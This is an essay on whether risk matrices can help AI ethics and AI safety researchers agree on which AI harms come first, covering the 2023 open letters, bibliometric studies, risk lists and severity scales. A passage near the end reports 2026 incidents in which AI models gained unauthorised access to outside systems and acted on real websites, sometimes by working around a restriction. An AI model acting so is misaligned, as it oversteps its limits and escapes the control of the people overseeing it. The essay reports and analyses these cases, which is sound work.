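# Can risk-assessment tools bring agreement between groups that rank AI harms differently?

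## The dispute over AI harms and the proposal to use a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table that sorts risks by how likely they are and how much harm they would do. Armed forces, airlines and drug makers use such tables to decide which risks to deal with first. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, proposed that people who disagree about the harms of artificial intelligence use one too. Some of them give priority to present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems or the exploitation of workers, while others give priority to catastrophes that more powerful systems might cause, up to human extinction.

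Henrik Skaug Sætra, of the computer science faculty at Østfold University College in Norway, and John Danaher, of the law school in Galway, wrote that disagreement over exact probabilities and impacts would remain even with a matrix, but hoped that the two sides would at least argue more productively. Others might want more from a shared assessment, such as a common list of priorities or a joint programme of regulation. How much of this a matrix can achieve depends on what the two sides disagree about.

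### The letters of 2023

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just taken leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, said in a talk that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other" (Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

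The dispute reached a wider public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. More than 31,000 people signed it, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories worried about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and in the same paragraph they asked about propaganda and job losses. Their proposed remedies included watermarks for synthetic media, audits, and liability for harm caused by AI. The letter's first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models.

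Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority of our time, for drawing attention away from harms that were already happening: exploitation of workers, data taken without permission, large amounts of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulators to make those companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes their co-author Margaret Mitchell as saying that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

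Two months later the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the world also had to address misinformation and malicious use. But Ryan Calo replied that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up inequality, damaging the integrity of information and using up natural resources. Joanna Bryson called existential risk a "fantasy" and saw the statement as an attempt to interfere with regulation, particularly the European Union's coming AI Act.

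Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the objection most relevant to setting priorities together. He acknowledged in an interview with VentureBeat that a person can care about both kinds of harm, but said that research funding and attention are limited, even if worry is not. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026). They also describe an objection from the engineering side, the scoping argument, which holds that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be too vague to build into a model.

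Some of the anger was about who gets heard and had little to do with the size of any harm, so a matrix of likelihood and severity could not capture it. Hinton had said on CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired in 2020 in a dispute over a paper, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Fast Company asked Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, about the remark. In the same interview, she said that the people who raised the earliest and most concrete concerns had generally been women, particularly Black women and women of colour.

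### Why the two labels fit badly

Writers commonly use "AI ethics" for those who put present social harms first and "AI safety" for those who put loss of control and catastrophe first. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts these terms "for the sake of convenience", and there is little other reason to use them. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) question each label. Concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position, so "ethics" does not distinguish one group from the other. Nor does "safety", since being arrested because of a biased algorithm is also a safety problem. Bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, so "short-term" is the wrong word for them, and failures of control are not "long-term" if they do serious damage within a decade. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argues against any definition of the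 field that sharply separates catastrophic harms from others.

Some people fit neither camp. Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning, told VentureBeat in 2023 that the extinction statement baffled him, yet he ranked cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure, as the greatest danger. Emily Bender, one of the four critics of the pause letter, rejected the division itself in a 2023 post that OODA Loop excerpted, calling talk of a "schism" between two camps ahistorical.

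The labels still reflect real differences. According to Bristow and colleagues, arguably the deepest is over probability. People on the safety side generally expect that autonomous systems beyond anyone's control will eventually be possible, while people on the ethics side consider the probability negligible for the foreseeable future. The groups also differ in their values. Safety research leans towards the utilitarian aim of serving the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. The distinction between estimates and values matters a good deal for a risk matrix, because evidence can in principle change an estimate but cannot determine how much extra weight the worst-off deserve.

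Bristow and colleagues also find that both groups doubt that technology companies usually take their responsibilities seriously, and that both support many of the same policies.

### How seldom the two literatures meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured how much the two fields deal with each other in print. They collected 3,555 papers, up to July 2025. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences. The other 1,780 came from an earlier collection of safety research and from the websites of safety laboratories and individual researchers. A language model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measures how directly a paper takes up the other field's positions, and "integration" how far it joins the concerns of both in one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which yields four ways of dealing with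 the other field:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Compartmentalized coexistence: 72 papers |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. In compartmentalized coexistence, researchers mention the other field's concerns next to their own without discussing its positions. In critical bridging, they map the disagreements openly and look for problems to work on together. Confrontation is rare, appearing in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers.

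Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tension between the fields, but the scoring behind their 95.4% figure cannot detect a refusal. A paper on corrupted training data whose author had no occasion to discuss discrimination counts as disengaged, as does a paper that cites the other field in passing. The share that never refers to the other field is lower, at 75% in ethics and 60% in safety. The scores are also somewhat unreliable. When the two researchers rated 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they looked at the model's reasons and revised some of their own ratings, so the later figures are not an independent check.

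Still, the general picture is probably right, since a quite different method gives a similar one. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. In their network of authors, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

This separation persists although the fields share several problems. Researchers in both study how to explain what an opaque model does, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, where training data come from, how people misuse AI systems, and what to do about weak governance. They tend to approach these problems with different aims. For instance, ethics researchers examine benchmarks with fair outcomes in mind, while safety researchers want to detect misuse or capabilities that nobody can control. The fields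 engage with each other most actively on whose values an AI system should learn. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with normative and moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones, and no bridging paper deals with robustness against attacks.

A shared research problem is a reason to cooperate, but it does not settle which harm should come first when money is short. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave aside cases where the two fields' goals exclude each other. The risk matrix is meant for deciding which harms take priority.

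### How a risk matrix works

A school bus company wants to decide which of its risks to deal with first, so it writes down two scales. Likelihood is how probable a stated harm is within a stated period, here one year. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Each scale has three levels, numbered 1 to 3, and each severity level has an anchor, an example that fixes what the level means. Each combination of a likelihood level and a severity level makes a cell. The company multiplies the two numbers and colours the cell green for a score of 1 or 2, yellow for 3 or 4, and red for 6 or 9.

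| Likelihood within a year | Minor (1): nobody hurt | Serious (2): a lasting injury | Catastrophic (3): several deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely (3):** above 1 in 2 | Yellow, 3: *a bus runs late* | Red, 6 | Red, 9 |
| **Possible (2):** 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 | Green, 2 | Yellow, 4: *a child falls while boarding* | Red, 6 |
| **Unlikely (1):** below 1 in 100 | Green, 1 | Green, 2 | Yellow, 3: *a fatal crash* |

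Standard risk management offers four responses. The company can tolerate the late buses. It can treat the risk of falls by fitting lower steps. It can transfer part of the cost of a crash to an insurer, though this doesn't make the children safer. Or it can terminate the activity that creates a risk, such as driving the mountain route in winter.

The late bus and the fatal crash get the same score, which most parents would find absurd. The company can easily change this by counting "catastrophic" as 10 instead of 3, so that the crash scores 10 and turns red. But that requires deciding how many late buses are as bad as one crash. Risk matrices also have mathematical flaws, but even a flawless one would require this kind of decision, which is easier for a bus company to make than for two groups who disagree partly about values.

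### Sætra and Danaher's proposal

Sætra and Danaher start from the definition of risk used by the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body: "the combination of the probability of an event and its consequence". This definition covers any kind of harm at any date, so present discrimination and future extinction can go into one table. They draw up a tentative table for society as a whole. They rate extinction through runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and bias and discrimination as extremely high likelihood but lower impact than extinction. They rate the environmental effects of data centres as highly likely, with a medium or low impact when compared with high-emitting activities such as construction. They add that a proper assessment might place all of these quite differently.

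They next argue that organisations routinely deal with very different risks at the same time. They imagine a chemicals company with high carbon emissions, where one executive worries about spills and another about whether the business model has a future. Sensible managers, they say, would work on both. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but the two executives share a company and a budget, and somebody there can overrule either of them. Nobody has that authority over AI researchers, their funders and the governments they advise.

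Sætra and Danaher take two principles from the same practice: effort should be in proportion to the level of risk, and responses to different risks should fit together. If so, taking extinction seriously need not divert anyone from work on bias. Riedl's point about limited funds is a problem here, because the parties can divide a budget in proportion to risk only once they agree on the levels of risk. Sætra and Danaher recognize this difficulty and treat it as another question to debate within the framework. The two sides might conclude that regulators' attention is less scarce than the critics fear, or that there is too little of it to address both kinds of risk.

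Putting a risk in the table commits nobody to act on it, which may appeal most to a sceptic. A company could acknowledge the extinction warning and tolerate the risk for now. In these terms, the pause letter was a call to terminate an activity for a while. Transfer is the weakest of the four responses at this scale because, as the two remark, making a risk someone else's problem is a nice option for corporations but not for society.

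This is also why they expect better dialogue. Someone who thinks the talk of extinction is overblown would have to argue that the other side gives extinction too much weight and another risk too little. The other side can answer that claim with evidence or an argument about values, which it cannot do with an accusation of bad faith.

Sætra and Danaher do not expect everyone to join in using a risk matrix. Bender has said that people concerned with existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres link longtermism to an ideology with roots in eugenics. For critics who hold such views, filling in a matrix probably concedes too much. Some scholars also regard choosing which risks to measure as a political act. Sætra and Danaher answer that people should evaluate a risk separately from the political effects of debating it.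 They see a slim chance of a truce with even the firmest critics on a few measures, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

All this is a prediction. Their article is a short commentary, and they did not test the method on members of the two groups.

### Four kinds of agreement

In a hypothetical example of what a shared assessment might achieve, Group A prioritizes present harms and Group B prioritizes catastrophic harms. Both groups rate the likelihood and severity of two harms over the next ten years on scales from 1 to 5, then multiply the two ratings for each harm.

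| | Discrimination by automated decisions | Catastrophe through loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 5 × 4 = 20 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| **Group B** | 5 × 2 = 10 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

A and B would agree on ratings if they gave each harm the same likelihood and the same severity. They already agree on half of these ratings, since both think discrimination is almost certain and both give the catastrophe the top severity. But even if they agreed on all of them, they might still rank the harms in a different order of priority. A could accept all of B's numbers and still insist that harms people are suffering now come before harms that may never happen, whatever the result of multiplying likelihood by severity.

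The groups can also agree on the ranking while their ratings differ. Suppose new evidence persuades B that A is right about the likelihood of catastrophe. B's score for catastrophe drops from 15 to 5, and discrimination now tops both lists, although the groups still disagree about how severe discrimination is. If the evidence instead persuades A that B is right, A's score for catastrophe rises from 5 to 15, which is still below its score of 20 for discrimination, so the rankings remain opposed. Agreement on a factual question may therefore bring the groups' priorities together or leave them opposed, depending on the answer.

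Groups agree on action when they support the same measures, which doesn't require the other kinds of agreement. The signatories of the pause letter and its critics both wanted watermarks for synthetic media. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group, jointly asked for three US policies against both current and future harms of AI, without needing to rank those harms the same way. Conversely, two groups might both rank loss of control first but disagree about whether to halt training or fund more research.

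The last kind of agreement is about where the groups differ, and they reach it when both can name the estimate or value that divides them. In the table they differ over the likelihood of catastrophe (1 against 3) and the severity of discrimination (4 against 2). The gap in likelihood looks like a difference in estimates. The gap in severity may be one of values, if B reserves the upper levels for deaths and A also counts lost jobs and lost rights. It may equally be a misunderstanding, if the two have different cases of discrimination in mind. Nobody can tell which from the numbers, so the groups would have to write down what each level means and why they chose it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly call for a shared vocabulary that separates empirical disputes from conflicts of value. This kind of agreement comes closest to the more fruitful dialogue that Sætra and Danaher hope for, but A and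 B could reach it in full and still spend their money on different things.

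## Choosing who takes part and which harms are listed

Before A and B can rate anything, whoever convenes the exercise chooses the participants, the harms they will rate and the period to consider. Some critics think these are the most important choices in the process. Once a harm has its own row in the table, officials and funders need a view on it.

### The objection that listing is political

Gebru and Torres trace talk of extinction from AI to a family of seven ideologies that includes longtermism, transhumanism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation. If they are right, adding a row for extinction to the table also adds one movement's outlook. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, describe how quickly such a warning can gain official standing. In September 2023 Ursula von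 der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's words about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament, less than four months after the center published them. The center also helped to draft a Californian bill that would have made companies test their models and answer for catastrophic harms, which the governor vetoed in 2024. These cases show that the warning reached legislators, but not that anyone working on discrimination lost money or attention because of it, which is the part of the distraction argument that most needs evidence.

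AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that investigates automated decisions, objects to ranking AI harms by multiplying their probability by the number of people affected. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They argue that even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any harm confined to the present. They call this false precision because the 1% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. They also see an illusion of neutrality. Putting extinction first seems to take no side because almost everyone agrees it would be bad, but dignity and justice lose weight merely because they are hard to count. They write that genuine dialogue is impossible as long as "one framework is designed to override the other".

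This objection is strong against a calculation with no upper limit, but weaker against a matrix with five severity levels, where extinction can score at most five times as much as the mildest harm listed. B may well find that cap absurd, but it stops one row from dominating all the others.

Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, make a more general argument that would apply to a chemical plant as much as to AI. They are engineers at Colorado State University and do not object to probabilities. They hold that hazards are real whether or not anybody lists them, as a corrosive liquid is, but that an analyst who calls something a risk has already chosen which consequences matter, to whom, over what period and for which decision. They also cite the political theorist Langdon Winner's point that the word "risk" can work in industry's favour. Calling a danger a risk prompts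 lengthy analysis instead of removal, and the danger may stay in place while the analysis goes on. So a critic of automated policing has a reason to distrust the table even if extinction isn't in it, because a practice the critic wants to end becomes an item to be scored.

The choice of convener also matters. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre for free-speech law at Columbia University, objects to rules that leave AI developers to identify the risks of their own products. Developers know their systems, but they lack independence and don't represent the public, and a firm's routines can filter out the information a regulator is looking for. The same doubts would apply to a matrix organised by an AI laboratory or by a foundation close to one of the two groups.

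### Whether staying away helps

The usual reply is that people allocate money and attention anyway, only less openly. AlgorithmWatch's own figures support this. Loi and colleagues count $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed to AI safety research. The foundation did this without the critics first agreeing to a risk table, and their absence from one would not reverse the spending. In a published assessment, people who favour such spending would at least have to write down how likely they think a catastrophe is, and why.

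The reply answers the claim that leaving extinction off a list keeps it off the agenda, since extinction reached the agenda without a list. It deals less well with who sets the terms. An informal allocation of grants does not suggest consensus. But if critics fill in a table whose rows and scales other people chose, a funder can cite their participation to support grants it would have made anyway. Openness also helps only if the result can change something. A foundation that reads the finished matrix and spends exactly as before still gains some legitimacy.

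So the reply gives critics a reason to join an exercise if they help set its terms, but little reason otherwise. AlgorithmWatch seems to take a similar position. Loi and colleagues say they are open to quantitative and forecasting methods as long as these don't obscure justice and autonomy, and the organisation is developing a fundamental rights impact assessment that compares risks and states the limits of doing so. Better terms would do less to answer Gebru and Torres's objection, because it concerns the ideas behind one of the rows.

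### Building a list from other people's lists

A convener who starts with a blank page will probably list the harms that he or she already worries about. Starting from published lists can avoid this. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected such lists in *The AI Risk Repository*, which they keep up to date. They searched one large index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for frameworks that classify AI risks, followed up citations and asked experts what they had missed. The first round produced 17,288 records. Software ranked these by likely relevance, and the team stopped after screening 7,945, when more reading was unlikely to turn up anything relevant. They kept 43 documents. Experts and readers have since recommended 122 more, of which 31 met the criteria.

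The team copied 1,725 risks from these 74 documents in their original wording and sorted them in two ways. One scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. The other has seven domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains. The collection is growing fast. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) reported a little over 1,000 risks from 56 frameworks in December 2024.

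Many of the 1,725 entries overlap, because they describe the same harm in different words or list a broad category alongside its parts. The number of entries on a harm reflects how much has been written about it, which is a poor guide to how much the harm matters. The repository contains no estimates of likelihood or severity.

It would mainly help A and B notice harms they had left out. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete one covers 20. Only 7% of the documents cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and just two cover the welfare of AI systems. General lists rarely leave out either of two broader areas. More than three quarters of the documents cover socioeconomic and environmental harm, and more than three quarters cover the safety and failures of AI systems. The second area includes ordinary unreliability as well as systems that pursue goals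 of their own, so its figure overstates how often B's main worry appears.

The repository's selection rules also leave gaps. Slattery and colleagues included only English-language documents that cover several kinds of risk and several sectors. They excluded studies of a single category, giving unfair decision-making as an example. A detailed account of how an automated system treats benefit claimants in one country would therefore not qualify, however good its evidence, and neither would a study only about biological weapons. People who have been harmed but have never written a framework are represented only if someone who wrote one considered them.

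This list is also a small test of the worry about conveners. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded it, and one of its ten authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Slattery and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the work. The list includes subdomains for the concentration of power, worse jobs, environmental damage and unequal performance across groups, so funding from one side did not keep out the other side's concerns. Critics can check this themselves because the team published its search protocol, its exclusion rules and all the entries, which few conveners do.

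### Three sources with different blind spots

Published frameworks mostly list the risks that researchers think of. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, compares these with two other sources. The first is Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, each with a "model card" that describes it. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. In 52,983 of those sections, the developer had left the template's request for information unchanged. A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the rest. The second source is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news reports and which held 869 incidents in January 2025. To represent the researchers' view, the team used an early version of the MIT repository with 967 risks. They sorted the entries from all three sources into the repository's seven domains.

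Among the seven domains, discrimination and toxic content make up 44% of what developers mention and 27% of the incidents. System failures and limitations make up 37% of what developers mention and 24% of the incidents.

| Share of all entries in each source | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use, including fraud** | 4% | 17% | 22% |
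| **Misinformation** | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| **Privacy and security** | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| **Socioeconomic and environmental harm** | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| **Overreliance and loss of human agency** | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

These percentages are shares of entries, regardless of how much damage each entry describes. An image search that offered a Barbie doll as its first female "CEO" and a deepfake fraud that cost Canadian immigrants thousands of dollars each count as one incident. The developers' column is the least reliable of the three because 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so a few widely copied paragraphs can change the percentages a lot. Still, the difference between 4% and 22% for malicious use is too large for me to attribute to copying alone.

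The incident record is also biased, because it depends on the news. Harms to society as a whole are slow and hard to trace to one system, so fewer reports of them appear, as Rao and colleagues point out. AI systems that pursue their own goals account for less than 1% of the incidents. A rule that admitted only harms with recorded incidents would therefore make it hard for A to list the concentration of power and for B to list loss of control, while fraud would be easy to list.

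### Events and continuing conditions

Even when both groups want a harm on the list, they have to decide whether the entry should name an event, its cause or something else. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four common meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. Each row of a risk matrix needs to name an event, and the matrix then adds the probability and cost. If one row reads "insufficient testing" and the next "a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice", the matrix counts part of the same harm twice, once as cause and once as effect.

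A fatal bus crash is easy to enter because it either happens within the year or doesn't. Discrimination by automated decisions is already happening, so its likelihood is close to 100% however the entry is worded, and the groups can disagree only about its severity. On most scales, one rejected loan application is a minor harm and ten years of rejections across a country are a major one, so whoever writes the entry has to specify which one it covers.

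The groups could turn discrimination from a condition into an event by adding a threshold, for instance that within ten years automated screening wrongly rejects more than a million job applicants in a single year. People can sensibly disagree about whether that will happen and later check who was right, but the entry would leave out any harm below the threshold. Alternatively, the groups could list discrimination as a continuing condition, record its present extent, its direction and who bears it, and judge its severity over the same ten years as every other row. The likelihood column would then give the chance that it continues at its present level or gets worse. This takes more work but is closer to what A is worried about. Troxell and colleagues similarly want assessments to record how a harm spreads over time and who bears it, because assessments built around single events handle chronic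 and cumulative harms badly.

Catastrophes can also build up gradually. Under what Kasirzadeh calls the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken the systems that societies depend on until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In the familiar scenario, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined 2040 in which convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, attacks on household devices have grown into attacks on power grids, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these ends civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to repair.

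A table whose only catastrophic row is "takeover by an AI system" leaves out the accumulative route to collapse. That route needs its own row, with a note listing the conditions that contribute to it. Without the note, raters may count the danger of collapse twice, once in that row and again when they rate the severity of surveillance or job losses.

Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative view can reconcile the two perspectives, and it does give B a reason to care about A's harms. Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, from violations of human rights through the erosion of democracy to a society that can't deal with existential threats, and consider it about as plausible as catastrophe through misaligned AI. But neither Kasirzadeh nor Loi and colleagues estimate a probability. Kasirzadeh's imagined 2040 is a thought experiment, and she accepts that not every social harm has existential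 implications. A may also dislike the reconciliation if discrimination now counts because of what it might lead to.

### Splitting and merging entries

The size of an entry can change its position in the matrix while everybody's beliefs stay the same. Suppose B puts the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control within ten years at 12%, and the matrix calls anything above 10% "possible" and anything below it "unlikely". As one entry, the catastrophe is possible. Now somebody divides it by the origin of the system: a company, an army or a criminal group. If each version has a 4% chance and only one of them can happen, the total is still 12%, but the table shows three unlikely harms. (If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, which is also above the line.)

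Splitting a harm into several entries can also inflate it. If "unlikely" scores 1, "possible" scores 2 and the catastrophe has a severity of 5, the single entry scores 10 and each of the three parts scores 5. Someone who reads the table row by row will think the danger has halved, while someone who adds up the rows, perhaps to divide a budget, will get 15 and think it has grown.

Splitting A's harms into separate entries can likewise lower their rating on the other axis, severity. If hiring, lending and welfare discrimination each affect 400,000 people, and a severity level begins at a million, one merged entry reaches that level but three separate entries do not.

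This can happen without cheating, because harms don't come in natural units. In an example from Troxell and colleagues, an analyst may treat a chemical store as one hazard or as several: an explosion, polluted groundwater, slow exposure of the neighbours, and failures that spread to other plants. Building the MIT repository required similar choices. It puts cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm into one subdomain but divides discrimination and toxicity into three, and a panel that used the 24 subdomains as its rows would adopt those choices.

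A and B can limit the damage by agreeing on how detailed the list will be before anyone gives a rating. They can also arrange the list as a tree, rate both each broad harm and its parts, and check that the ratings are consistent. If B's ratings for three parts add up to 12% but B rates the whole at 5%, B needs to explain the difference.

### When a feared harm becomes a documented one

Sorting the two groups' concerns by the evidence for them was fairly natural in 2023, and a list of only documented harms would have been close to A's.

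That has changed, at least for the milder forms of what B fears. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that several models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes further cases where Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended, sometimes by working around a restriction. Several of the websites belonged to US government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

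The entry "AI systems act outside the limits set for them" would now pass a strict test of documentation, but "catastrophe through loss of control" would not. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the October cases and considered them significantly less severe than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September. The two entries belong in separate rows, so that evidence for the first isn't mistaken for evidence of the second. How much the first should raise anyone's estimate of the second is a question about likelihood.

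The evidence also comes from the company whose models misbehaved. Anthropic chose what to publish and withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to protect their systems. This problem is common with harms that occur inside laboratories. A's complaint about developers who assess their own products also applies here, to evidence that helps B.

### Conditions for a shared list

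Neither group can control a joint list of harms. Each should be able to add an entry that meets rules both have accepted, without the other's permission, but neither should be able to delete, merge or split entries alone. Critics who object to listing extinction at all could not keep it off the list, but they could attach their objection to the entry for later readers to see. The groups would also have to choose the convener together and publish who is funding the work.

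The admission rule should require a clear description more than proof. An entry would state who suffers the harm, how, and over what period, whether it is an event or a continuing condition, and which larger entry it belongs to. Rao and colleagues likewise want a standard format that at least gives the situation in which the harm occurs. They cite a model card whose stated risk is that the model "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to many different harms or to none. Each entry can also have a label showing the kind of evidence for it, whether recorded cases, experiments or argument. The label is easy to change when the evidence changes, and the events of 2026 suggest that the groups should review it often. The MIT team considers additions twice a year.

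People exposed to the harms also need to take part, with a say in which harms are listed. Rao and colleagues name users, affected communities and civil society organisations among those missing from all three of their sources. Troxell and colleagues would keep the experts' leading role in technical matters, but they argue that affected people may know of harms that formal models miss, and should therefore take part before assessors decide what to count. US guidance on federal agencies' use of AI already requires a weaker form of participation, in which agencies consult affected people, including about how to reduce risks. But according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the guidance only lists possible methods and leaves the choice to the agency.

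It is easier to find people to represent those affected by A's harms than by B's. Rejected job applicants and the workers who label training data can speak for themselves. A global catastrophe would threaten everyone alive rather than a specific group, and the future generations on whose behalf longtermists argue cannot take part. If only people who have already suffered harm get seats, the participants will lean towards A. If B's researchers sit as representatives of future generations, nobody can check whether those generations would accept them. The two groups would have to agree on how to divide the seats before they draw up the list, knowing that the division will affect which harms are listed.

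## Putting unlike harms on one severity scale

Once A and B agree on a list of harms, they can start judging how bad each would be. This was easy for the school bus company because its severity levels all described injuries to people. A matrix for AI has to fit deaths, lost money, violated rights and damaged elections onto one scale. Whoever writes the scale's anchors therefore decides, for everyone who uses it, how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another.

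### How anchors set trade-off rates

The table shows the top three levels of an invented five-level scale for harms across the world. A harm belongs to the highest level at which it meets any anchor.

| Severity level | Deaths | Money lost | Wrongful refusals of a job or loan | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5, catastrophic** | 1 million or more | $10 trillion or more | 1 billion or more | Most democracies lose free elections for ten years |
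| **4, major** | 100,000 | $1 trillion | 100 million | One country loses free elections for ten years |
| **3, serious** | 10,000 | $100 billion | 10 million | One country has to rerun a national election |

A rater only has to find the right row, but anyone who accepts the table also accepts that one death is as bad as a loss of $10 million or 1,000 wrongful refusals. These are trade-off rates, the amounts of one harm that count as equal to one unit of another. The $10 million is close to the figure US regulators have used to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. A rate for refusals is much harder to derive. The rate in the last column is stranger, because it treats ten years without free elections as equal to 100,000 deaths in any country. That is about a quarter of the population of Iceland, but about one person in 14,000 in India.

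Without the anchors, each rater still trades harms off against one another, but at a private rate. This matters more when there are more raters, as in the trial described later, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI harms.

People who write severity scales often do not justify them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for unsafe behaviour in AI models. Most count only passes and failures, while 36 distinguish levels of severity. Of those 36, 14 justify their levels, for instance by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. These benchmarks mostly grade what a model writes, which should be easier to grade than damage to a whole society.

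Yu and colleagues also built their own scale for testing how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They started with a clinical tool that has levels from 0 to 3 and asked experts how much each level should count, which gave weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. If the level numbers were the weights, three cases at level 1 would be as bad as one case at level 3. With the experts' weights, it would take ten. That number is still a judgement, but a reader who prefers five can see which weight to change and redo the calculation.

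Occasionally an institution has already put a number on a harm. To estimate what copyright failures might cost a chatbot company, Yu and colleagues use a typical figure for statutory damages, about $31,600 per case. No court has set damages for a decade without elections, so A and B would have to negotiate that figure themselves.

### The same facts, opposite rankings

Suppose A and B agree on all the facts about two harms over the next ten years. They accept a 0.1% chance that AI causes human extinction, and they expect automated systems to wrongly refuse jobs or loans to 100 million people, once each. With 8 billion people alive, the extinction risk amounts to 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million expected deaths. That figure is an average over a 99.9% chance that this harm kills no one and a 0.1% chance that it kills all 8 billion.

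Dividing 100 million refusals by 8 million expected deaths gives 12.5 refusals per expected death. The refusals rank first if fewer than 12.5 of them are as bad as one death, and extinction ranks first if it takes more than 12.5 to equal one death.

| Refusals that count as one death | 100 million refusals, counted in deaths | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| **10 (Group A)** | 10 million | Refusals |
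| **12.5** | 8 million | Neither |
| **1,000 (Group B)** | 100,000 | Extinction |

The groups agree on every fact but rank the harms in opposite orders. The invented severity scale above uses B's rate, so A would have conceded B's ranking by accepting the scale.

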